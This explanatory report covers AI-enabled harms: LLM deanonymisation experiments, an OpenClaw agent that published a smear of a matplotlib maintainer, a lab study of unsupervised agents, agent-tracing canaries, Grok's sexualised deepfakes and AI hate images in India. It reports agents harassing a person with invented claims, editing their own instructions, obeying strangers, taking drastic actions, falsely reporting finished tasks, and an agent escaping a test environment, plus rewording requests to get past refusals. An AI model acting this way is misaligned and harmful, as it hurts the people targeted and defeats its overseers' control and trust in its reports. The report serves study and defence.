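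Because nobody can check the models' answers for real interviews, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews. They based each on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on a Reddit forum, and they blocked search results from that forum. The best five set-ups included the right name among their suggestions for 47% to 48% of the interviews. Most of the suggestions were wrong, but the models' confidence ratings distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones well. When Wen and Li counted only confident answers, precision in the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

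Ko and colleagues, a separate group, got similar results with old data. They gave agents a few noisy film ratings and asked which of 1,000 Netflix users had made them. With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method. They also gave a Gemini agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006, chosen because they contained many clues. The agent found 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

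### Lower cost or greater ability

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models make deanonymisation cheaper without necessarily exceeding what people can do, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. This is convincing for their main experiment, but the lower cost is still a large change. Investigators used to spend their time on a few important targets, whereas a harasser can now try to identify everybody who annoyed him, at a few dollars each. In the expected-harm formula, this raises the share of people who try and the number of victims per success, even if a professional could already have found any one of those victims.

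But a model's price matters only if the model is good enough at identifying people. On 143 of the artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified up to 95%. Wen and Li call this a "qualitative shift" within roughly a year. The result compares the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either can beat a good detective.

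Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people in Wen and Li's study without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training. This looks like more than a cheaper form of detective work, because few investigators remember the biographies of that many strangers.

AI models have also reportedly recognized writers from short passages. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from text she had never published, some of it from her school days. A friend got the same result on another computer, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). Tom Chivers repeated the test successfully with part of his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but the book is a weak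 test because it may well have been in the model's training data. The Semafor article also reports that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

Amateurs who tried to repeat Piper's result had mixed success. In the forum thread *Claude knows who you are*, a self-described minor internet writer found that Opus 4.7 reliably named him, while another reader had four successes and four failures and thought the model had relied more on topic than on style. The same writer later reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that Opus 4.8, the next version, refused far more often and never named him correctly. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had suppressed the ability or the model had simply become worse at the task. If Anthropic did suppress it, a determined user might get around the restriction, but one reader pointed out that an official who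 tricks a model into naming a dissident has no easy way to tell whether the name is right.

### Who is most exposed

People who write a lot about themselves and also have a public life under their real name are the easiest to find, but they are often not the people with the most to lose. Exposure may cause some embarrassment for a programmer with a second account, but it may show a violent man where the woman who left him now lives.

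When an abuse survivor asks for advice on a support forum, the person looking for her already knows her job, her illnesses and the ages of her children. Many of these facts are nowhere on the web. None of the experiments gave the agent that kind of knowledge, so the measured recall could understate her risk of being identified. The cases of stalkers who used chatbots don't yet show anyone using such knowledge to identify an anonymous poster.

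Governments have a similar advantage over dissidents, since they can combine posts with their own records. For a member of a persecuted minority, such as a gay person or a religious convert in a hostile country, the post itself may be the offence, and the authorities lack only the person's name. Even a harmless account can become dangerous once it is linked to a name. The AOL histories included searches about health, legal trouble, debt and family crises, and Ko and colleagues point out that identifying the user turns them all into one person's record.

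### Defences

Chatbot refusals offer limited protection against deanonymisation. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably detect it, because it can be split into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising a profile or ranking search results. Chatbots can also identify people without being asked to. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked a record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an apparently innocent analysis.

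In Wen and Li's test of 143 interviews, telling the models not to identify anyone cut their average success rate from 75% to 22%, and two set-ups stopped naming people altogether. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still found the person's name online for 62% of the interviews but left it out of its answer. Someone who runs an open-weight model can omit the instruction, and two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most successful in the test.

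Organisations can disguise interviews or chat logs before publishing them, but removing names is not enough. After software had masked the names in those 143 interviews, at least one model still identified 85% of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering the average success rate to 34%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

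Having another AI system rewrite the text works better still. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 53 real interviews that an agent had already linked to a person, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. After the rewriting, agents could identify 0 to 7 of the people, depending on the attacking model and the version of the method, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary name removal. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information a researcher would want. The method isn't guaranteed to work against stronger models, and the more capable attackers in the test already identified more people than the others did.

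Websites can make it harder to unmask thousands of people by restricting access to data, for example by limiting how fast a program can download users' posts. *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post by the researchers behind the Hacker News experiment, calls restricted access the most effective short-term measure. But it would hardly slow someone who is interested in a single account and can read it in a browser.

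Individual writers have fewer options. Changing their style makes their texts harder to attribute, but *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) found that an earlier study probably overstated the effect. Changing style would also do little against the agent in the Hacker News experiment, because the agent relied mostly on what people said about themselves.

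Joshua Swanson, one of the researchers on that experiment, recommends a new account for each truly sensitive question, according to wjamesau, in *Warning LLMs able to de-anonymize*. The advice makes sense because a single post contains fewer clues than an account kept for years. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, with a year's gap between them, and their software matched about a third of the pairs at 99% precision. They took the comments from archives that anyone can download, so deleting an old account now may not prevent identification.

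## The AI agent that published an attack on a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent looked through the public record of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and published an article attacking his character. The agent may have done this without being told to, in which case the attack was not deliberate harm.

### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library has about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of poor AI-written contributions that strained the volunteers who check new code. The project therefore required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code.

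The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model of the user's choice to memory, tools and a scheduler. As Willison (2026) noted, it offered a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh turned it down. He had found the improvement himself and set it aside as practice for new programmers, even though writing it up took him longer than making the change would have.

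The agent described its next steps in a blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's contributions, found at least seven accepted changes of the same type, and accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% speedup but not the agent's 36% speedup. It published the article and linked to it under the rejected code. The post lists "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons. By the agent's account, all of this took about two hours.

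The article, about 1,100 words long, called Shambaugh prejudiced and insecure, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. Shambaugh answered politely and explained the policy. The agent then apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but the article stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the particular machine, so they would not have accepted the change from a person either.

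### What the operator told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. They had told it to check for mentions of itself, respond to comments and keep a blog, all on a schedule it managed itself. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent told them about a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the bad reaction to its article, they wrote "you should act more professional". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published.

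The operator's account is weak evidence, because nobody can check it and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the rest of the account suggests that the operator left out a "not".

The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not back down when it is right, but also not to be an asshole and to prefer charm to cruelty. The file does not mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about not backing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed.

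The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and it is harder to say whose safeguards failed. Somebody planning an attack might switch models this way, but so might somebody who cared about privacy or cost.

The agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code, is better evidence. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have done this by hand, but a person can send one sentence to a running agent at any time without it appearing in the public record. Daniel Feenberg made this point in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), arguing that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

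### How similar agents behaved in a laboratory

An experiment from the same month gives some idea of what OpenClaw agents do when their owners leave them alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave, which produced eleven case studies.

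The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after being told to act independently, and seldom scheduled tasks for themselves unless told to. This makes a wholly unprompted attack on Shambaugh somewhat less likely. But MJ Rathbun's operator says they told it to schedule its own work and stop asking what to reply. If so, those instructions removed a habit that might have led the agent to show the operator the article before publishing it.

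The agents also obeyed people who did not own them. In the first case study, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed the agent to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so after she twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email program and lost access to its owner's mail. In other cases, agents gave away sensitive information, and some passed libellous claims to one another.

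A harasser might therefore not need their own agent if they can persuade someone else's to do the work. The harasser would then be a stranger to the agent's owner, who might know nothing about the harassment. Victims also have reason to doubt an agent that says it has removed something, because several of the agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, so their results do not show how common any of them are. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, though many ordinary owners probably ignore it too.

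### Whether the harm was deliberate

Shambaugh gives odds for each explanation. They are the judgement of one person, who was the target of the attack, but he has published the evidence for and against each explanation.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Deliberate harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Yes |
| The operator wrote combative instructions and paid little attention | 75%, together with the next row | Only if the operator wanted attacks of this kind |
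| The agent made its own instructions more combative | 75%, together with the row above | No |
| A person wrote the article and pretended to be an agent | 5% | Yes |

He thinks the truth lies between the second and third rows, meaning that the operator wrote some of the file, the agent changed other parts, and nobody specifically asked for an attack. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though 20% may be too low a probability that someone ordered the attack. Much of what Shambaugh lists, such as the speed of the research and the prose style, shows that an AI wrote the article but is weaker evidence about whether somebody asked for it.

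If the operator ordered the attack, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool. If they only wrote a belligerent personality file, they were careless, and perhaps reckless. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) also classifies harm by what the operator intended, whether or not the operator is responsible for it. Its example of unintentional harm is a company's agent told to stop customers from cancelling, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and starts harassing people.

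The law often depends on intent as well. A reader of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so someone whose agent blackmails a stranger without being told to may not be guilty of it. People who do want to cause harm can exploit this by writing a file that hints at the harm they want, leaving the agent unsupervised, and blaming the software afterwards.

Whoever caused the attack, the operator could have ended it and chose not to. They knew about the article by the time they told the agent to be more professional, yet they kept the agent running for six days and left the article up. An operator can delete an agent's posts and turn it off, so the agent was wrong to argue in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. MJ Rathbun stopped its activity on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

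Shambaugh thinks it matters little who was behind the attack, because the next target faces the same danger either way. He adds that if an agent can attack someone by accident, a person could easily make one do it on purpose. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people who misuse AI benefit when everyone treats the result as an innocent malfunction. Shambaugh is right about what agents can do, but the cause matters for predicting how often attacks will happen. The number of deliberate attacks depends on how many people want to hurt someone, while the number of accidental ones depends on how many people run agents carelessly, which is probably a much larger group. The remedies differ too, because the threat of punishment may deter a harasser but won't prevent an accident the operator never foresaw.

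### What an agent adds

A spiteful programmer could have written the same article in an afternoon, so in this case the agent added little to what a person could already do. But it saved its operator attention by doing the research, writing, publishing and follow-up, while the operator contributed a few words at a time. Samuel Hammond's imagined stalker relied on the same ability to keep going unsupervised.

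At two hours per target, one agent working around the clock could attack twelve people a day, and a hundred agents could attack 1,200. Shambaugh similarly expects that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands. Neither estimate accounts for websites closing the accounts or the cost of running the models. Most harassers also have only one victim in mind. For them, an agent matters more because it doesn't get bored, and because people who would never spend an afternoon on a grudge might spend ten seconds instructing an agent to act on it.

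Safeguards might stop some such attacks. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article when a user asks on their websites. But a reader replied that nobody would ask for a smear in those words, and that people would instead request an emotional response to discrimination, which is a fairly ordinary writing task.

### How much damage one article did

Shambaugh kept his position, and the agent did not get its code accepted. In his first post he called the attack "ineffectual as it was", but he soon came to think it was more persuasive, because about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its blog and not his. That estimate is his impression from the comments he happened to see, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some people who had heard only one side.

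He was also unusually hard to hurt. He recognised his attacker as an AI agent straight away, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger turning up at his door. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and he had the time and skill to publish a reply within a day or so. A teenager or a small shopkeeper would have none of these advantages. But most attacks on unknown people would get almost no readers. This one became famous largely because an AI agent had written it, and such articles would stop being news once they were common.

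An article that few people read can still do harm if one of them is an employer. Shambaugh worried that a recruiter's chatbot might find the accusations and repeat them. Something similar happened within days, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability in journalism working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. An anonymous agent can't be held accountable in the same way because it has no reputation or career to lose.

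Blackmail, which MJ Rathbun did not attempt, would be worse. An agent that found a real secret, perhaps by unmasking an anonymous account as in the Hacker News experiment, could threaten to reveal it.

Few cases of harassment by agents are known. A reader of Shambaugh's blog wrote that a stalker had flooded her social media page with 300 bots that used her personal information, until she deleted the page. Nobody has confirmed her story, and simple scripts could have done this without a language model. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) cited that case and was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples. Matias expects both accidental and directed harassment to become more common. The lack of a collection may mean that such attacks are rare, or that victims can't tell when an agent is behind one.

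### Tracing an agent to its owner

Anyone can run OpenClaw without registering, so Shambaugh had no way to find the operator until they chose to write to him. Chocron and colleagues explain why finding an operator is difficult even when a large company supplies the model. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is paying for it. The company logs every request to its model and the account that made it, but doesn't know which of its many sessions produced the attack.

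Their solution is to plant a signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. It works in three steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will find it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply.
2. The agent passes the content to its model, so it ends up in the company's log.
3. The authorised body gives the company the signal and a narrow time window, and the company searches its log for the matching account.

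A malicious operator could defeat this by having another program reword everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also hide signals in the content's meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Rewording does not remove these signals, and an operator who strips out the meaning leaves the agent unable to do its job.

One such signal would match many innocent sessions, so the method combines several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million sessions in the time window and that each signal turns up by chance in one session in fifty. If the signals are independent, the expected number of false matches with *k* of them is:

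false matches = 1,000,000 × (1/50)^*k*

Two signals would leave 400 innocent sessions under suspicion, but four would leave an average of 0.16, so a session that matched all four would very probably be the right one.

In tests with agents that handled messages, browsed the web or carried out cyber tasks, the simple codes identified the right session almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide. The signals based on meaning still worked well when the operator was. Chocron and colleagues also found that the search was fast enough to use on a large company's logs.

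The method would probably have worked on MJ Rathbun, because the agent read the replies to its code. Its operator said it used models from several providers, so the authorised body would have had to ask each one. But the method depends on companies keeping logs and agreeing to search them, and it fails if the agent never reads the planted content. It also leads only to an account, which someone may have stolen or opened with false details.

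Investigators can already trace individual agents without it, by combining records from websites, networks and payments. Chocron and colleagues say the problem is the number of cases. They cite a 2026 intrusion in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but learned whose agent it was only when its investigation and OpenAI's came together. A person complaining about one abusive blog post is unlikely to get that much help, so a quick search could matter more to them than to a company.

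The same search could expose people who have done nothing wrong, for instance if a government asked who owned an agent that published criticism of it. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis and keep records for audit. These safeguards protect users only where the authorities respect the law. The method also does not cover operators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no company has a log to search.

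## Grok and the mass production of sexualised images

Few people could set up an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh, but weeks before that attack, almost anyone with an account on the social network X could get a sexualised picture of a stranger. They only had to reply to her photo and ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to change it. Grok posted the result in the same conversation, where she and her followers could see it.

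These pictures were deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, recordings or videos that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Sexual deepfakes were already common, because "nudify" apps and websites had for years let users turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude.

### The surge and X's restrictions

At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. It had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, TechSpot reported, and added image editing in December. Some users soon began asking Grok to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation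 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 8 January X restricted image requests to Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. People who did not pay could still use the separate Grok app and website. About a week later X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing, and declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover the app and website either, so users could still make sexual images there in private. X had also promised to stop the "undressing" only where it is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

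In March xAI put image generation in the app and on the website behind a subscription too. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

### How many images there were

Several groups tried to measure the scale. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, used a Google model to classify 20,000 Grok images collected without filtering for content. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok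 flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed one day's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), the only large academic study, covers the period after the restrictions. Its dataset contains about two million public conversations with Grok, about 50,000 of which included a Grok-made image that the researchers could still retrieve.

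| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | About 6,700 an hour |
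| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | A user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it | About 3% of conversations with an image |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000, the CCDH's 65% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. Definitions explain far more of the gap, because the CCDH included men and children and counted any swimwear or underwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, fairly close to the 200,000 a day that the New York Times figure implies.

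The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The January totals don't show how many people were victims or how many images were made without consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess consent. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, but they were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok, for any kind of request including questions, were to somebody else's post. In the later data, Fontana and colleagues found that only 57 of 1,526 confirmed requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

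Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition and had no data from before the restrictions, so the difference between 65% and their 3% doesn't show that the sexualised share fell. Their 3% may also be too low. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person reviewed those and confirmed 1,526. Apart from a small test sample, nobody reviewed the other 47,000 or so. If the model wrongly passed over just one in every hundred of those, the true share would be about 4%.

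There is better evidence that Grok's account made fewer images of any kind. In Bouchaud's December data, at least a quarter of the posts that called on Grok asked for an image. In the data from February and March, 2.5% of conversations contained an image. Although the first figure measures requests and the second measures results, a tenfold difference is hard to explain without the restrictions.

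### A better model or a free button

According to Fontana and colleagues, someone who wanted a sexual deepfake before Grok had to find a tool, get a photo of the target, make the image in private, and post it somewhere. On X, the tool and usually the photo were already there, and making the image also published it.

The timing suggests that this convenience, together with the publicity, mattered more than the quality of the model. The number of images rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, with no report of a new model in that time. The number fell when X began to charge, although paying users had the same model. The December editing tool was an improvement, and without it there would have been nothing to publicise. But nudify apps could already edit photos in the same way, often more explicitly, and most of the people who used Grok for this had presumably never bothered to find one.

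Older sites give a rough idea of how many sexual deepfakes people made when it took more effort. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the comparison with Grok's millions is loose. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan is a closer comparison, because people there post a photo and ask a stranger to alter it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, collected 42,234 threads from the board over 48 weeks and read the opening posts of 1,000 of them. About 86% of these were requests for sexual deepfakes, which works out at a little over 100 requests a day across the whole board. Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, far more than the board would have produced even if every thread had led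 to dozens of pictures.

In the expected-harm formula, the free button raised the number of people with access and, probably even more, the share of them who tried. Making these images may have looked harmless because other users were doing it and the network's owner joked about it. The effect on the harm per victim is less clear. Many of the pictures were milder than those a nudify app makes, but Grok's appeared under the woman's own post, whereas an image that stays on a stranger's phone may never reach her.

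After X began charging for the feature, the remaining abuse was fairly concentrated. Fontana and colleagues traced their confirmed cases to 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine accounts would therefore have noticeably reduced the abuse.

X does not seem to have tried very hard to prevent this. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). But the problem on X would not have ended if Grok's account had refused such requests. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes posts there that advertise other undressing tools, and adds that X blocked the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch's research into them.

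A more capable image model would probably not make pictures like these much more harmful, because they are already realistic enough to humiliate someone. Better models could matter more for video. Wider access would increase the harm more, especially if other social networks added a similar button with equally weak safeguards.

### What it does to the people in the pictures

"Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January under a sexualised picture of herself. Research on how Grok's victims fared afterwards is still lacking, so the best guide is older work on intimate images made or shared without consent. In a 2021 study summarised by Fontana and colleagues, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people. The harm went beyond the first shock and included broken relationships, isolation and victims' feeling that their existence was under threat.

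Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe similar findings from other research on sexual deepfakes, including victims' severe distress and humiliation in front of people they know. Some perpetrators use the images to extort money or to silence someone. The images often come with a name or other identifying details, which can lead strangers to harass and stalk the victims.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a fake bikini picture. Some women may find one merely annoying, while others may be unable to face colleagues who have seen it. But avoiding the risk was itself a burden, because users took the source photos from ordinary posts and a woman could protect herself only by posting no pictures or leaving X. For a politician, journalist or musician, that means giving up part of her work. Nobody has measured how many women stopped posting pictures or left X because of Grok.

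Most of the targets were not famous. Bouchaud's software recognised a public figure in only 6% of all Grok images. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the targets in their data as private individuals and most of the rest as celebrities, online creators or politicians, but their model put people in the right category only about half the time. About 81% of targets presented as women, which is a more reliable figure.

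### Investigations without a verdict

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for a few weeks or less, and the British prime minister raised the possibility of banning X. X introduced its two main restrictions during this period. It is impossible to say how much they were due to the threats and how much to bad publicity, but both had an effect sooner than any formal procedure.

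Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and has not yet issued even a provisional finding against the company. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site.

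The European Commission is also still investigating. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services, and Vergnolle points out that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. She argues that X could not legitimately leave out a chatbot so closely tied to the network. If the Commission accepts this omission, other platforms could leave their riskiest features out of their reports too.

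In June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law, which makes Canada one of the few places with an official finding. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. The people suing include Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato, both over fake sexualised images of themselves.

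Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must also build in adequate safeguards (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), so a general-purpose chatbot can break the law even if it isn't advertised as a nudifier. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the ban covers a person's "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so many of Grok's bikini pictures may fall outside it.

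A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too early to judge the ban, but it shows the difference between X, which has a lot of revenue to lose, and a small site that can move to another country.

### The Take It Down Act

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement took effect only on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the surge on X. James Strahler, one of the stalkers described earlier, was the first person sentenced to prison under the Act.

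Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the new law discouraged people from making deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later after losing a service provider. The researchers followed the deepfake sections of three other forums until the end of September. For each forum, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the bill passed. They used the later gap between the deepfake section and its control to estimate the combined effect of the law and the closure.

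Deepfake activity went up. One forum had 737 more posts a week than its control, and the 4chan request board had about 3,300 more. On the third forum, the section for AI-generated images grew, but the sections for celebrities and other fakes showed no clear change.

This is good evidence that passing the law did not deter people, but much weaker evidence that it moved them from one site to another. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before the House vote. Image tools were also improving that year, which would increase deepfakes and leave other pornography unchanged. The method would count this pattern as an effect of the law. The data also end well before the 48-hour rule applied.

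Another gap in the law is that it holds sharers and platforms liable, but not people who request the images, teach others to make them or promote the tools (*It Takes a Forum*, 2026). Forum members know about this gap and continue to do these things.

A removal deadline should help victims on X especially. In a 2024 audit described by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported test images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When they reported images for breach of copyright, X removed them quickly. So the company could act promptly when it had a legal reason to. But images can still spread widely within 48 hours. In January 2024, a post on X with fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had more than 47 million views before it came down.

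### Free expression and wrongful removal

A short deadline encourages platforms to delete images before checking them, because they can be penalised for wrongly keeping an image but usually not for wrongly deleting one. The research on Grok suggests that mistakes would be common. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person, even though they had far more time than a moderator does. The human reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations that their AI model flagged. A platform that deleted everything such a model flagged would remove many lawful pictures.

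Some of those could be satire. Donald Trump was the third most common named target in the study, and Musk was also on the list. A crude picture of a president may be political comment, even if the same picture of a classmate is plainly abuse. Powerful people are also well placed to demand removals, and *It Takes a Forum* warns that enforcement by a single agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could be selective. Musk went further in January, accusing the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". His accusation is hard to accept as a defence of altering private people's photos without asking them, but it is a fair warning about giving officials broad powers to block a whole network.

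Checking images before publication avoids much of the conflict. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms examine the whole request, including the original photo and the result, before the chatbot posts anything. If X had used their model for this and blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped the 1,526 confirmed images and wrongly refused about 2% of all image requests. A user whose request is wrongly refused loses a picture nobody has seen yet, which is a much smaller loss than having a published post deleted.

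## AI-made hate images of Muslims in India

The Grok pictures mostly harmed one woman at a time. People also use image generators against whole communities. In India, Hindu nationalist accounts post AI-made pictures attacking the country's roughly 200 million Muslims. The subject can be invented, such as a snake in a skullcap or a man sabotaging a railway track. The most serious fear is that these images will lead people who see them to commit violence.

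### What the accounts posted

The fullest evidence is in *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. The center's researchers picked 297 public accounts that posted in Hindi or English. They found 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Muslims that these accounts had posted between May 2023 and May 2025.

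| Platform | Accounts | Posts | Likes, comments and shares | Average per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 146 | 509 | about 773,000 | 1,500 |
| Instagram | 92 | 462 | about 1.87 million | 4,000 |
| Facebook | 59 | 355 | about 143,000 | 400 |

The study's headline figure is much higher, at 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.5 million of those are views, nearly all on X. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. India has an estimated 900 million internet users, so even if each view had come from a different one, the posts would have reached less than 3% of them in two years.

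The reach of such images is certainly larger than the study measured, because the researchers looked at so few accounts. The center's director told Nikkei Asia that the sample was "only a microcosm". But the researchers chose accounts with large followings and a record of posting hate, so nobody can extrapolate from them to all of Indian social media.

Sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement (6.7 million), followed by dehumanising images such as the snakes (6.4 million) and conspiracy theories (6 million), according to The Mooknayak's *Synthetic Hate*. These totals include views, so a few viral posts could have determined the order. The conspiracy theories include "Love Jihad", the claim that Muslim men seduce Hindu women to convert them, and "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims cause train crashes. Other posts made violence look charming. One showed a Hindu mob's 1992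 demolition of the Babri Masjid mosque in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

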